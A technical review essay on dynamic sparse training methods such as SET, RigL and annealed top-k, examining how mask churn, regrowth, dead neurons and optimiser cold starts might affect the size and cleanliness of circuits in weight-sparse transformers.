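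Evidence from pretraining complicates this advice. Randrianantenaina and colleagues cite *The Journey Matters* (Jin et al., 2025), which found that the average number of parameters during pretraining predicts the final loss better than the final number does. That favours schedules that stay dense for longer, up to a point. The best one began pruning after 25 percent of the training compute and finished at 75 percent. By this measure, the exponential schedule should have done worse than the linear one, because its average density is about 8 percent rather than 25 for a target of 1 in 500, the density of the sparsest model in the replication. But its loss was slightly better. Jin's rule may not extend to such low densities, where a sudden last cut could raise the loss by more than the extra weights had lowered it.

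Choosing which weights to remove also matters more with nested masks, because mistakes are permanent. At 90 percent sparsity, Randrianantenaina and colleagues' perplexity was 20.98 when they scored each weight by its magnitude times the average size of its gradient over the preceding interval, and 32.64 when they used magnitude alone. Nowak and colleagues had found that a similar score did clearly worse than magnitude in prune-and-regrow training. Several things could explain the reversal. Averaging gradient sizes matters, because the advantage vanished when the gradients kept their signs and could cancel out. Randrianantenaina and colleagues also rank weights across the whole model, where raw magnitudes may not be comparable between layers, while Gao and colleagues rank them within each matrix. Regrowth could also contribute, because a crude removal rule does less harm if the method can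 restore connections it removed by mistake. Annealed top-k training uses a crude rule and has little chance to correct mistakes, at least late in annealing.

The rapid schedules that Gao and colleagues mention come closest to separating the two differences. A model that becomes sparse within the first few steps gets almost no dense training, but its mask is still selected by top-k at every step. Its similar final loss suggests that a long dense phase isn't essential for capability. Circuit sizes for those models would show whether the same is true for interpretability.

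## How much do masks change, and when do they settle?

Researchers have measured mask changes in image classifiers since 2020 and in transformers since 2024. The sparsest of those classifiers kept less than 1 percent of their weights, but the transformers kept at least 10 percent. The results are therefore only a rough guide to a transformer with 1 nonzero weight in 1,000.

The studies also measure mask change in different ways. Mask churn compares the masks at two points in training. Other measures compare the current mask with the first one, or count every connection that has ever been active. These measures can give different results. If training swaps the same two connections back and forth a thousand times, churn stays high, but the mask never gets far from its starting point and the network has tried only one extra connection.

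### The distance between two masks

Comparing the masks of two networks entry by entry can mislead, because the order of hidden neurons is arbitrary. If two neurons trade places along with all their connections, the mask changes but the network's behaviour doesn't. Liu, Van der Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Topological Insights into Sparse Neural Networks*, proposed a distance that allows for this. Let G₁ and G₂ be the sets of inputs to two neurons. Their distance is the number of inputs that only one of them has, divided by the number that at least one of them has:

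d = |(G₁ \ G₂) ∪ (G₂ \ G₁)| / |G₁ ∪ G₂|.

A neuron with inputs 1, 2 and 3 and a neuron with inputs 2, 3 and 4 are at distance 2/4 = 0.5. The method computes this distance d, which ignores the values of the weights, between each neuron in one network's first hidden layer and each neuron in the other's. It finds the one-to-one pairing with the lowest total distance and averages the distances over those pairs. It then puts the second network's neurons in the matching order and moves on to the next layer. A result of 0 means the masks are identical, and 1 means they share no connections.

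Liu and colleagues used this distance to track SET in an MLP trained to classify CIFAR-10 images, with two hidden layers of 1,000 neurons and a density of 0.7 percent. SET replaced 20 percent of the connections after each of 900 epochs. By the end, the first layer's mask was at a distance of about 0.8 from its starting point, which they call a totally different topology.

That may be too strong. If two neurons have equally many inputs and share a fraction s of them, their distance is (2 − 2s)/(2 − s), so a distance of 0.8 corresponds to sharing a third. Over the whole run SET made about 180 replacements for every active connection. Had every connection run the same 20 percent risk each time, essentially none of the originals would have survived. Most of the churn must have fallen on weak, recently added connections while a core of older ones stayed in place. (The conversion is rough, since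 neurons differ in their number of inputs and the pairing picks whatever match looks closest.)

Networks that start with similar connections also become less alike under SET. For Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, the group made ten MLPs with a density of 0.6 percent, changing 1 percent of the connections from each network to the next. The most distant pair began about 0.2 apart. Late in training, distances had reached about 0.6, which by the same conversion means that some 43 percent of the connections differed. Yet test accuracy ranged only from 87.3 to 88.0 percent. Ten CIFAR-10 networks with unrelated starting masks also ended far apart, with accuracies between 64.9 and 65.6 percent.

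The masks improve as they change. The group saved masks every 100 epochs from CIFAR-10 networks at 0.5 percent density, then trained a network from fresh random weights with each mask held fixed. Later masks gave higher accuracy, and the gains came fastest at the beginning. But with masks saved after about epoch 400, the retrained networks no longer matched SET's accuracy, so part of that accuracy came from the weights that had developed along with the mask. In *Deconstructing the Structure of Sparse Neural Networks*, Van Gelder, Wortsman and Ehsani (2020) ran a similar test on ResNet-18, a small image classifier, and found that masks from RigL outperformed random masks even after the weights were reset.

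### The share of connections ever tried

A year later, Liu, Yin and colleagues (2021), in *Do We Actually Need Dense Over-Parameterization?*, argued that prune-and-regrow training works because it tries so many connections over time. Their measure, the in-time over-parameterization rate, is the share of all possible weights that have ever been active. If M₁ to M_u are the sets of active connections after successive updates and N is the number of possible weights, then

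R = |M₁ ∪ M₂ ∪ … ∪ M_u| / N.

R equals the density with a static mask but can approach 1 under prune-and-regrow training, even though no more than a few percent of the weights are ever nonzero at once.

Under their hypothesis, a trial counts only if the new weight trains long enough to grow past the pruning threshold, and R doesn't measure whether this happens. The group varied the interval between SET's mask updates in several image classifiers. As the interval shortened, R rose, and accuracy rose with it at first but then fell quickly. With updates every 10 to 30 steps, some networks eventually tried every possible connection but did much worse than networks with a static mask.

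Even reliable exploration can improve accuracy only slightly. In tests of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at 5 percent density, with updates every 3,000 steps, the group varied R by changing the share of connections replaced at each update. Accuracy was 93.3 percent at R = 0.10, 93.9 percent at R = 0.24 and 93.8 percent at R = 0.35.

RigL tried fewer distinct connections than SET in an MLP on CIFAR-10. Liu and colleagues suggest that growing connections by gradient keeps leading to similar masks. RigL was more accurate in short training runs, but SET overtook it in long ones. On ImageNet, RigL remained better, presumably because SET's random growth takes too long to find the useful connections in a large network. RigL tried 83 percent of the possible connections in a ResNet-50 at 10 percent density and 93 percent at 20 percent density, with settings chosen to encourage exploration.

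Such coverage would be hard to reach in the models that matter for circuits. Suppose random regrowth replaces a fraction f of the active connections at each of U updates, at density d. Each update then picks any given untried connection with a probability of about f·d, so

R ≈ 1 − e^(−f·d·U).

Xiao and colleagues trained their largest model with f = 0.2 and 1,000 updates. At a density of 0.1, training with those settings would try practically every connection. At a density of 0.001, it would try about 18 percent, most of them once and for only 100 steps. If wide exploration makes prune-and-regrow training work, a very sparse transformer needs far more updates, with more steps between them so that new connections have time to train, and therefore a much longer run.

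### Early settling in image models

Other image experiments suggest that most of the useful changes come early. Jayakumar, Pascanu and colleagues (2021), in *Top-KAST*, introduced a method that stores a value for every weight and sorts the weights of each layer by magnitude into nested sets:

- Set A holds the largest weights, up to the target density. The model computes its output with these alone.
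- Set B holds all of A plus the next-largest weights. Gradients update everything in B.
- The reservoir C holds the rest, which training neither uses nor updates.

A weight in B but outside A can grow over many steps and then enter A. Weights in C can rise in the ranking only when others shrink. To encourage this, the method penalises the magnitude of weights in A, penalises those in B but outside A more strongly (by a factor of one over the density), and does not penalise those in C.

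The group followed the mask of a ResNet-50 on ImageNet for 32,000 steps, with 20 percent of the weights in A and 50 percent in B. The fraction of entries that differed between masks 5,000 steps apart fell as training went on. Only about 5 percent of the weights that began in the reservoir ever became active, mostly near the start. The reservoir was half the network, so those weights were about 2.5 percent of the total, and at most 52.5 percent of the possible connections were ever active. In the 2021 experiment above, RigL activated 93 percent in the same architecture at the same density.

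Part of this settling may simply reflect the learning rate, which dropped tenfold at three points in the run. Smaller steps make it harder for weights to change rank, whether or not the mask is any good. A second experiment is more informative. With A at 10 percent and B covering every weight, the group stopped updating the inactive weights partway through, which leaves the mask nearly fixed:

| Updates to inactive weights stop at step | Accuracy (%) |
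|---|---|
| 0 | 68.26 |
| 5,000 | 72.05 |
| 16,000 | 74.14 |
| 32,000 (end of training) | 74.65 |

The first 5,000 steps supplied about 59 percent of the total benefit, and the whole second half only 8 percent.

Van Gelder and colleagues found even earlier settling with Discovering Neural Wirings (DNW), a method that also keeps the largest weights active but updates all the stored values. They counted each neuron's incoming connections in a small MNIST network at 9.5 percent density. Most of the change in these counts happened in the first epoch. After that, neurons with many inputs tended to gain more, and those with few tended to lose some.

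A stable count is weaker evidence than a stable mask. A neuron can swap all thirty of its inputs for thirty others without changing the count, but a circuit depends on which inputs the neuron has. The group's freezing test avoids this problem. In ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, they let DNW change the mask for the first few epochs and then froze it. Letting the mask change for longer brought diminishing returns, but accuracy was still highest when they never froze it.

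Fixing the mask early hurt SET more than DNW. In 2021, Liu and colleagues trained networks at 5 percent density for much longer than usual. When they fixed the mask after the first 200 or 250 epochs, the networks performed much worse than those whose masks kept changing. This is likely because DNW has a gradient for every absent weight at every step and can find the promising ones quickly, while SET has to find them by chance. How long a mask needs to keep changing probably depends on the growth rule and the density, so we can't assume that the first epoch is enough for transformers.

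### Measurements in transformers

The usual measure in transformers is the flip rate, the fraction of all mask entries that change in one optimiser step. Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) defined it in *Accelerating Transformer Pre-training with 2:4 Sparsity*. Their models keep two of every four neighbouring weights, a density of 50 percent, chosen by magnitude from a stored dense copy. The group says that in a healthy run the flip rate rises at first and then falls toward zero.

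In an encoder-decoder transformer for translation, the flip rate instead stayed high when gradients updated the stored weights without extra decay on the masked ones. Pairs of weights with nearly equal magnitudes kept replacing each other in the mask. The validation loss was 4.164, compared with 4.033 when a moderate extra decay pushed masked weights toward zero and 3.978 for a dense model. The strongest decay suppressed flips the most but gave a loss of 4.060, so fewer flips didn't always mean a lower loss. *S-STE* (2024) cites a flip rate that stayed at 6 percent throughout training, and notes that every late flip wastes some of the earlier optimisation.

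Flip rates at different densities are not directly comparable. Replacing one connection changes two mask entries, so at density d, a flip rate of r means that training replaced a fraction r/(2d) of the active connections. At 50 percent density, a flip rate of 6 percent means that training replaced 6 percent of the active connections per step. At a density of 1 in 1,000, the flip rate could not exceed 0.2 percent, even if training replaced every active connection.

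A mask can change a lot over training and still have a low flip rate near the end. *Pruning Large Language Models with Semi-Structural Adaptive Sparse Training* (2024) retrained GPT-2 and measured flips relative to both the previous check and the first mask. With an annealed version of the decay, the mask moved further from its starting point but flipped less between checks at the end of training.

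Annealed top-k masks are suspected of freezing, and one variant in *Sparse-BitNet* offers indirect evidence. In a 500-million-parameter model, blocking the gradients of masked weights kept the flip rate much lower throughout training and made perplexity worse. The mask settled too soon. Masked weights in this variant keep their old values, whereas annealed top-k returns them to zero, but in both methods a masked weight can't grow over several steps. The same model reached a perplexity of 26.31 when trained sparse from the start, and 27.48 when trained densely for the first three-quarters of the run and then switched to sparse. A late mask leaves the model little time to adjust, though this switch was abrupt and the density was 75 percent.

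Those models all choose masks by ranking stored weights. *Brain network science modelling of sparse neural networks* (Zhang, Cerretti and colleagues, 2025) studied prune-and-regrow training itself. It tracked the share of connections ever tried in a 60-million-parameter LLaMA at 10 percent density over 5,000 steps. Its growth rules score an absent connection by the pattern of existing connections around it, without gradients. A rule that always took the highest scores stopped finding new connections after about 1,000 steps, which the paper attributes to the rule restoring connections that pruning had just removed. Random regrowth kept finding new ones, and a rule that sampled connections according to their scores fell in between.

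Trying more connections didn't lower the loss by itself. In the main comparison, at the same size and density, the older method with deterministic growth had a perplexity of 35.01, SET had 35.26, and the new method with sampled growth had 33.03. The methods also differ in other ways. RigL also always picks the highest scores, so it could get stuck in the same way, but its scores are gradients, which vary from batch to batch.

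In SET and RigL, the training settings also largely determine churn. RigL's schedule ends mask updates before training is over, so a stable mask late in a run doesn't show that the search has succeeded. Xiao and colleagues' algorithm keeps replacing connections until training ends. The age of the surviving connections would be more informative than churn, because it distinguishes connections that last from those that are constantly replaced.

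### Why timing matters for circuits

Before a network has learned to close a string, moving connections can only help or hinder that learning. Once a circuit exists, moving connections could break it or add an input that interferes with it. So two runs with equal total churn could end with quite different circuits if one moves its connections early and the other late.

Pruning by magnitude removes the connections with the smallest weights, so it probably spares most edges of an established circuit, as the surviving core in the SET networks suggests. Edges that a circuit needs but that have small weights are at greater risk. If every connection instead had a 20 percent chance of being removed at each update, the nine-edge string-closing circuit would survive one update intact only 13 percent of the time (0.8⁹).

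Adding connections may do more harm than removing them. Xiao and colleagues saw loss spikes after regrowth, but not when they removed connections from a 240-million-parameter LLaMA without adding any. The spikes were larger in larger models and when updates were bigger or less frequent. They show that late regrowth can disturb a working network, though we can't tell from a jump in overall loss which computations suffered.

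However, the size of the disturbance depends on Adam's settings. By the group's formula, the first step of a new weight late in training is (1 − β₁)/√(1 − β₂) times the learning rate, a factor of 3.16 with their β₂ of 0.999. With the β₂ of 0.95 that Gao and colleagues use, the factor is 0.45. Prune-and-regrow training might have much smaller spikes with those settings. If a test of late churn used a β₂ of 0.999 instead, a problem caused by the optimiser could be mistaken for an effect of moving connections.

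None of these studies extracted circuits, so none shows whether masks settle before or after circuits form. SET's many masks reach similar accuracy, but their circuits may not be equally readable, because a network can produce the same outputs through a few shared neurons or through hundreds of partial contributions. A large distance between masks doesn't imply different circuits either. Two image classifiers that read from neighbouring pixels with almost the same information can be far apart by Liu and colleagues' distance while computing nearly the same thing in nearly the same way.

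## Could regrowth make circuits smaller and cleaner?

Regrowth could help circuits by bringing dead neurons back into use, finding better places for connections, or moving connections from useless units to useful ones. It could also lower the loss at a given L0, which would leave room to make the model sparser. Any of these could happen without the others. Most of the evidence comes from image networks and concerns accuracy or the positions of connections rather than circuits.

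### Dead neurons and the four-connection floor

Gao and colleagues report that their training leaves many dead neurons, which makes it less efficient, and they hope for better ways to reinitialise them. Extraction leaves dead neurons out of a circuit, but they can still enlarge it indirectly. If L0 is fixed and half the neurons are dead, each live neuron has on average twice as many connections as it would if all were in use, and so more room for unrelated functions. The group's result on width supports this, since a wider model with the same L0 had both a lower loss and smaller circuits. Reviving dead neurons would widen the working part of the network without adding parameters.

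Gao and colleagues' own remedy is the exception in the top-k step, which leaves every neuron and attention channel at least four nonzero weights. This floor worsens the loss and has an unclear effect on interpretability, and they aren't sure they would use it again. They suspect it keeps some irrelevant neurons that training would otherwise discard. If so, randomly sampled nodes could look more polysemantic with the floor.

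The floor can also use up much of the connection budget. At the usual width of 2,048 channels and a density of 1 in 1,000, an MLP neuron has about two incoming and two outgoing weights on average. Even if the four protected weights can be any mix of incoming and outgoing, almost nothing is left for neurons that need more. In a model four times as wide at the same density, a neuron would have about 16 weights on average, and the floor would take a quarter of them.

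Lasby, Golubeva and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamic Sparse Training with Structured Sparsity*, ran into a similar problem with RigL. They wanted every neuron in a layer to have the same number of incoming weights, which makes sparse networks faster to run. In their first version, no neuron could drop out. A second version removed neurons that had few important weights and gave their connections to the rest. The table shows accuracy on image classification, with a vision transformer in the last row:

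| Network and sparsity | RigL | Equal inputs, all neurons kept | Equal inputs, neurons can drop out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet-22, 99% | 84.9 | 76.9 | 82.7 |
| ResNet-50, 99% | 51.4 | 48.7 | 51.5 |
| ViT-B/16, 90% | 76.4 | 71.3 | 76.0 |

Keeping every neuron alive lowered accuracy, and letting some die recovered most or all of the loss. The version that lets neurons die still gives the survivors equal numbers of inputs, so equal counts alone don't explain the loss. When connections are very scarce, a network may do better with fewer neurons that each have enough inputs to compute something useful. That is a reason not to revive every dead neuron. But this seems to conflict with Gao and colleagues' models, which benefited from width even though each neuron had fewer connections. Both could be true if extra neurons give training more candidates to choose from, even when many end up unused.

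Neither RigL nor SET reliably revives a neuron that has lost all its connections. A neuron can also die with its connections intact, if its activation is never among the largest quarter that the model keeps. All its weights then have zero gradients, so RigL's growth rule does not favor giving it new ones. In practice RigL removes neurons; Lasby and colleagues found that 10.9 percent of the neurons in a ResNet-50 had disappeared after RigL training at 95 percent sparsity. To revive a disconnected neuron, a method would have to add an incoming and an outgoing connection together, with at least one starting with a nonzero weight.

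### A second chance for removed connections

Regrowth might also remedy the inefficient search for masks that Gao and colleagues suspect in annealed top-k training. The inefficiency may arise because annealing removes most connections while the network is still fairly dense, when many paths carry the same information and no single path matters much. It can't come from trying too few connections, since annealing starts with all of them active, whereas prune-and-regrow training at the same final density might try less than a fifth of them.

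Suppose a neuron needs a total weight of 0.6 on some signal, and two channels carry nearly identical copies of it. Training may settle on a weight of 0.3 for each. If the cutoff then rises to 0.4, both weights are pruned and the neuron loses the signal, although a single weight of 0.6 would have survived. The gradients on the two pruned weights are large, but under annealed top-k neither weight can grow past the cutoff in a single update. RigL could restore the signal at its next mask update.

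This is the best mechanism I can't put a number on, 

because no study has counted how often annealing loses a signal this way. Recovering the signal also wouldn't guarantee a smaller circuit. The two absent weights have nearly the same gradient, so RigL might restore both, and the circuit would have two edges where one would do.

Some of the excess in real circuits comes instead from duplication. In the circuit that counts nested brackets, an attention layer repeats the work of the layer before it and writes the result to the same channel. When Gao and colleagues replaced the later layer's contribution with a linear function of the earlier one, the pretraining loss rose by 0.0007 nats per token, compared with 0.004 when they removed it. Most of the later layer's contribution to that channel is therefore redundant. Training could have merged the two without new connections, by strengthening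 the earlier connection and letting the later ones fade. But the loss doesn't penalise duplicates, so there was little pressure to merge them, and regrowth wouldn't change that.

### Concentrating connections on useful units

There is good evidence that prune-and-regrow training distributes connections unevenly. Lasby and colleagues describe RigL's networks as having fewer but more densely connected neurons. In their vision transformer at 90 percent sparsity, some neurons had up to ten times as many incoming weights as the average for their layer. (That sparsity leaves out the attention layers' input matrices, which stayed dense. Counting them, the model was about 68 percent sparse.)

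Yin, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamic Sparsity Is Channel-Level Sparsity Learner*, studied the channels of image networks, which are roughly the counterpart of neurons. Under SET and RigL, up to 60 percent of channels became sparser than they had been at the start. That figure is less striking than it sounds, because moving connections at random would leave about half the channels with fewer than before. A second test is more convincing. The group trained a ResNet-50 with RigL on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and then removed the channels with the smallest average weights, counting absent weights as zero:

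| Channels removed | Smallest average weights | Chosen at random |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.9 | 76.9 |
| 10% | 76.9 | 43.0 |
| 20% | 76.9 | 11.7 |
| 30% | 71.8 | 3.8 |

A fifth of the channels contributed nothing to accuracy, so the useful computation had gathered in the rest.

Other studies have looked at whether connections move to the most informative inputs. *Quick and Robust Feature Selection* (2020) used SET to train an autoencoder, a network that reconstructs its own input, and ranked the inputs by the total magnitude of their connections. On handwritten digits, the central pixels stood out after ten epochs. In *Where to Pay Attention in Sparse Training for Feature Selection?*, Sokar, Pechenizkiy and colleagues (2022) sped this up by growing connections at inputs that the network reconstructs badly or already weights heavily. Connections gathered on the informative pixels after one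 epoch, sooner than with SET's random growth.

They also tested the methods on Madelon, an artificial dataset in which 480 of the 500 inputs are noise. Each method picked 20 inputs, and a separate classifier used only those. The classifier reached 82.1 percent accuracy with SET's inputs, 83.3 percent with guided growth's and 60.2 percent with a dense autoencoder's. When the guided rule ignored reconstruction errors and relied only on existing weights, accuracy fell to 55.5 percent. On a set of speech recordings, SET did worse than the dense autoencoder, with 74.6 percent accuracy compared with 80.9 percent.

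These comparisons don't isolate the effect of moving connections, which would require a static mask of the same density. Sokar and colleagues mainly compare the method with SET, dense autoencoders and classical input-selection methods. *Automatic Noise Filtering with Dynamic Sparse Training in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023), which applies the same idea to agents with noisy inputs, names two dense methods as its baselines. A static mask might show part of the same effect, because it too can learn small weights for useless inputs. *Quick and Robust Feature Selection* found that the total magnitude of an input's connections was a better guide to its usefulness than their number. SET's large lead over a static mask on CIFAR-10 suggests that moving connections improves accuracy, but it doesn't show that concentration was the reason.

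Annealed top-k training should also concentrate connections on useful inputs, because a weight from an input that is always blank gets no gradient, shrinks through weight decay and drops out of the top k. The evidence that regrowth does this is therefore a stronger reason to prefer it to a static mask than to annealing.

### Fewer neurons or cleaner neurons

Concentration can reduce the number of active neurons without giving each neuron a single function. Suppose tasks A and B each need a separate neuron that reads from two channels and writes to one, so each task's circuit has three edges. If one neuron does both jobs instead, it reads from four channels and writes to two, and the model still has six weights. The circuit extracted for task A keeps two of the reads and one of the writes, so it still has three edges.

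The circuit-size score is the same in both cases, but the shared neuron is polysemantic. In text where both tasks come up, inputs for B will also affect the output for A. Extraction freezes B's inputs at their averages, which hides this interference. Comparing the circuit's edges with all the edges of its components would reveal it, because the separate neuron uses all three of its edges for task A, while the shared neuron uses three of six. Gao and colleagues compared edges this way for the string-closing circuit, which uses 9 of 41.

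A neuron with ten times the average number of inputs could serve ten different functions or combine many pieces of evidence for one, and we can't tell which from the number of connections alone.

Two older studies directly measured the interpretability of units in pruned image networks. In one of them, *Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks*, Frankle and Bau (2019) repeatedly removed 20 percent of the remaining weights from a ResNet-50, reset the others to their values from early in training, and trained again. They then compared the image regions where each unit was most active with regions that people had labelled as colours, objects, scenes and so on. A unit counted as interpretable if the overlap, divided by the combined area of the two regions, exceeded 0.05. Pruning didn't increase the number of interpretable units among the 2,048 in the last group of layers. The number held steady until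 16.8 percent of the weights remained, then declined along with accuracy.

After pruning removed 89 percent of the weights, nearly 80 percent of the originally interpretable units were still interpretable, and about 70 percent of those responded to the same concept as before. This procedure kept every unit, but Frankle and Bau point out that removing unnecessary units could raise the percentage of interpretable ones without making the network more interpretable. Similarly, a higher share of interpretable neurons after RigL training might mean only that the useless ones were gone.

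Von Rad and Seuffert (2024), in *Investigating the Effect of Network Pruning on Performance and Interpretability*, pruned GoogLeNet, another image classifier, in three ways. They scored interpretability by how closely the images that strongly activate a unit resemble one another. This score had a correlation of only 0.092 with the share of weights removed. However, the score is doubtful, because networks whose predictions were nearly random still scored high, and the output units, each of which stands for a single class, scored low.

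Neither study used regrowth, and the networks that still classified well kept more than a tenth of their weights. Both studies examined units one at a time, so their results don't conflict with the smaller circuits in sparse transformers. A unit can respond to the same concept before and after pruning even if the number of connections needed to explain its response falls from thousands to a handful.

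### Lower loss and larger circuits

Regrowth would be useful even if it only lowered the loss at a given L0 and left circuits unchanged. Researchers could then reduce L0 until the loss returned to its old level, and get smaller circuits.

It isn't clear that regrowth lowers the loss. Without special adjustments, SET and RigL did worse than a static mask in Xiao and colleagues' language models. In image networks, better starting weights can also reduce regrowth's advantage. *Sparser, Better, Deeper, Stronger* (2024) trained a ResNet-56 on CIFAR-10 with a static mask and orthogonal starting weights, which help signals pass through many layers without growing or fading. Its accuracy was slightly below that of SET and RigL, but within a standard deviation of both. Some of regrowth's usual advantage may therefore come from compensating for poor starting weights.

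Even a real improvement in loss might not shrink circuits. Training on more tokens also lowers loss, but Gao and colleagues found that it generally didn't improve the trade-off between loss and circuit size at the budgets they used, because circuits tended to grow as loss fell. Stricter extraction can't explain the larger circuits, because the target task loss stayed the same. Perhaps longer training spreads each behaviour over more small contributions, though Gao and colleagues don't test this.

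Their results show no fixed relation between loss and circuit size:

| Change to annealed top-k training | Pretraining loss | Circuit size |
|---|---|---|
| Lower L0, same total parameters | Worse | Smaller |
| Wider model, same L0 | Better | Smaller |
| More training tokens | Better | Generally larger |

Regrowth resembles both of the changes that lower the loss. It gives a fixed number of connections more possible positions, as a wider model does, and it keeps improving a network whose size doesn't change, as extra tokens do. It isn't yet known which similarity matters more for circuits.

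The token result is a particular concern because prune-and-regrow training needs long runs. Evci and colleagues found that sparse training benefits significantly from more steps, and increasingly so at higher sparsity. In the ResNet-50 results that Lasby and colleagues compile, training RigL five times as long added 2.2 percentage points of accuracy at 80 percent sparsity, 5.0 at 95 percent and 10.5 at 99 percent. The last gain may be inflated because the longer run kept its first layer dense. If language models follow the same pattern, RigL would need many more tokens to do well with only 1 in 1,000 weights nonzero, and those tokens could enlarge its circuits even if regrowth improved the mask.

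Training both methods on the same number of tokens would remove that confusion, though it could leave RigL undertrained. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) compares dense models with models trained by the top-k recipe this way, using 5 billion tokens and the same optimisation settings for all its supervised runs. For regrowth, runs at several token counts would be more informative because they would show whether its circuits also grow as the loss falls.

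## Could regrowth scatter a computation across the network?

The argument against regrowth is that it could scatter a computation over several steps. Pruning removes a small weight that a circuit needs, and regrowth repairs the damage through units that already serve other functions. The new connections disturb the surrounding weights, and some are added too late to finish training. After hundreds of mask updates, a computation that once ran through a handful of edges could involve many shared nodes. No study has followed the whole sequence, but there is evidence about each step.

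### A small weight can carry a large signal

Magnitude pruning looks only at the weight, but a neuron receives the weight times the activation. Suppose a neuron reads from two channels:

| Channel | Weight | Typical activation | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| B | 0.06 | 8 | 0.48 |

Magnitude pruning would remove B's weight before A's, although B's contributes five times as much. Removing it may also harm several tasks at once, because one weight can take part in many circuits and contribute differently to each, as Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim point out.

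Activations this large are possible even though the models of Gao and colleagues use RMSNorm, which rescales the residual stream before each layer so that its values have a root-mean-square of 1. RMSNorm doesn't limit each channel separately, so in a stream with 2,048 channels, a single one could reach about 45 if the rest were near zero. Gao and colleagues also found that a few large values dominate the residual stream more as the weights become sparser, so the problem may be worse in weight-sparse models. The models also don't rescale an MLP neuron's activation before multiplying it by the neuron's output weights and adding the result to the residual stream.

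Removing the smallest weights works well in practice. Nowak and colleagues found that adding gradient information to the pruning score didn't help at low density. When Xiao and colleagues pruned a language model without regrowing anything, the loss didn't jump. But removing the query from the string-closing circuit barely raised the pretraining loss, so pruning could also break a small circuit without much effect on average loss.

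Annealed top-k training also removes weights by magnitude, so it has the same risk while k is falling. The risk continues in RigL because RigL must remove a quota of weights at every update, even if all the remaining weights are useful.

RigL can restore a connection it has just removed, but it probably won't do so immediately if the connection was useful. The algorithm in the RigL paper (Evci et al.) computes gradients before it removes any connections. A useful weight that has finished training has an average gradient near zero, so it ranks low as a candidate for regrowth. Its gradient grows only after the connection is removed, and RigL doesn't check for regrowth again until the next update, usually 100 steps later. By then, other weights may have started to compensate.

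### Repairs through busy units

As the update worked by hand showed, RigL tends to add links from very active units to units with large errors. Repairs may therefore run through units that already serve other tasks. No study has tested this hypothesis on circuits.

A small example shows how it could happen. In a batch of 100 tokens, a neuron's output should be 0.5 higher on two tokens and is correct on the other 98. A dedicated channel has an activation of 1 on those two tokens and 0 elsewhere. A busy channel has an activation of 3 or −3 on every token, and happens to be positive on those two. For a squared-error loss:

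| | Dedicated channel | Busy channel |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient magnitude (RigL's score) | 1 | 3 |
| Best value for the new weight | 0.5 | 0.0033 |
| Share of the squared error it can remove | 100% | 2% |

RigL picks the busy channel because it scores connections by how steeply the loss falls at first, not by how far the loss can fall. The busy channel adds noise on the other 98 tokens, so its best weight is tiny.

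Pruning partly corrects this mistake, because a weight of 0.0033 will probably be among the next removed. But the error remains, so RigL may choose the same connection again. The outcome could be worse if several busy channels each carry part of the missing signal. Their weights could then grow large enough to survive pruning, and RigL might never try the dedicated channel. The repaired circuit would have more edges, each starting from a node that other computations also use.

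Dietrich, Gressmann and colleagues (2021) provide some indirect support for the first outcome in *Towards Structured Dynamic Sparse Pre-Training of BERT*. They trained sparse versions of BERT, a transformer that learns to fill in missing words. With gradient-based regrowth, the range of connections that training explored collapsed, so they switched to random regrowth. Repeatedly choosing the same few connections would produce such a collapse, although they don't attribute it to busy units.

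Results are mixed on whether gradient-based regrowth gives a lower loss than random regrowth. Xiao and colleagues compared the two with the rest of their improved method unchanged, and random regrowth gave lower perplexity at all four densities. In image models, RigL (gradient-based) usually does better than SET (random), but choosing connections with large gradients may explain only part of its lead. *Gradient Flow in Sparse Neural Networks and How Lottery Tickets Win* (Evci, Ioannou and colleagues, 2020) tested an inverted RigL that activates the connections with the smallest gradients. On ImageNet at 80 percent sparsity, it reached 73.8 percent accuracy, compared with 74.4 for normal RigL and 72.9 for SET.

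SET adds connections at random, so it doesn't favour busy units, but most of the connections it adds are useless. At a density of 1 in 1,000, with 20 percent of connections replaced per update, each update has about a 1 in 5,000 chance of adding a particular absent connection. If either of two connections would restore a lost signal, SET would need about 2,500 updates on average to add one of them. Until then, the existing weights have to make up for the loss, which could also spread the computation across the network.

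Some scattering happens without any regrowth phase. Gao and colleagues report that, especially in harder tasks, their circuits still spread concepts across several nodes that also have other functions, though much less than dense models do. They suggest that a little superposition across small groups of nodes may be advantageous, or that much wider models would eliminate it. Finding a scattered circuit in a RigL model therefore wouldn't show that regrowth caused the scattering.

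Annealed top-k may also favour busy units somewhat, since an absent weight enters the mask only if its update is large. Adam would normally cancel a busy unit's advantage by dividing each update by the recent size of the gradient. But Gao and colleagues use a large ε of 0.1 in the divisor, so larger gradients still produce larger updates when all of them are much smaller than ε.

### New connections disturb training

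The evidence for disturbance is more direct, because Xiao and colleagues saw loss spikes after regrowth but not after pruning alone. Under both SET and RigL, at a density of 0.25, the loss jumped after each prune-and-regrow update and then gradually recovered. When regrown weights kept their old Adam averages, the spikes nearly disappeared.

Xiao and colleagues call the problem a cold start. A new weight has no history, so both of its running averages start at zero. After its first gradient g, they are

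m = (1 − β₁)·g and v = (1 − β₂)·g².

Adam normally corrects for the zero start by dividing m by 1 − β₁ᵗ and v by 1 − β₂ᵗ. But t counts steps from the beginning of the run, not from the arrival of the weight. Late in training both divisors are close to 1, so they correct nothing. Ignoring ε, the size of the first update is

η·|m|/√v = η·(1 − β₁)/√(1 − β₂),

where η is the learning rate. The gradient cancels out, which leaves the factors given earlier: 3.16 with a β₂ of 0.999, and 0.45 with Gao and colleagues' 0.95.

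The first update isn't even the largest, because m builds up faster than v. If the gradient stays the same, the same equations give these updates, as multiples of the learning rate:

| Steps since the weight arrived | β₂ = 0.999 | β₂ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.16 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 4.25 | 0.61 |
| 5 | 5.80 | 0.86 |
| 10 | 6.53 | 1.03 |
| 20 | 6.24 | 1.10 |
| 100 | 3.24 | 1.00 |

An established weight with a constant gradient would move by 1 times the learning rate. Real gradients change sign, so most updates are smaller than those in the table. Even so, with β₂ = 0.999 a new weight can move several times as fast as an established one for 100 steps, while with β₂ = 0.95 it never moves much faster.

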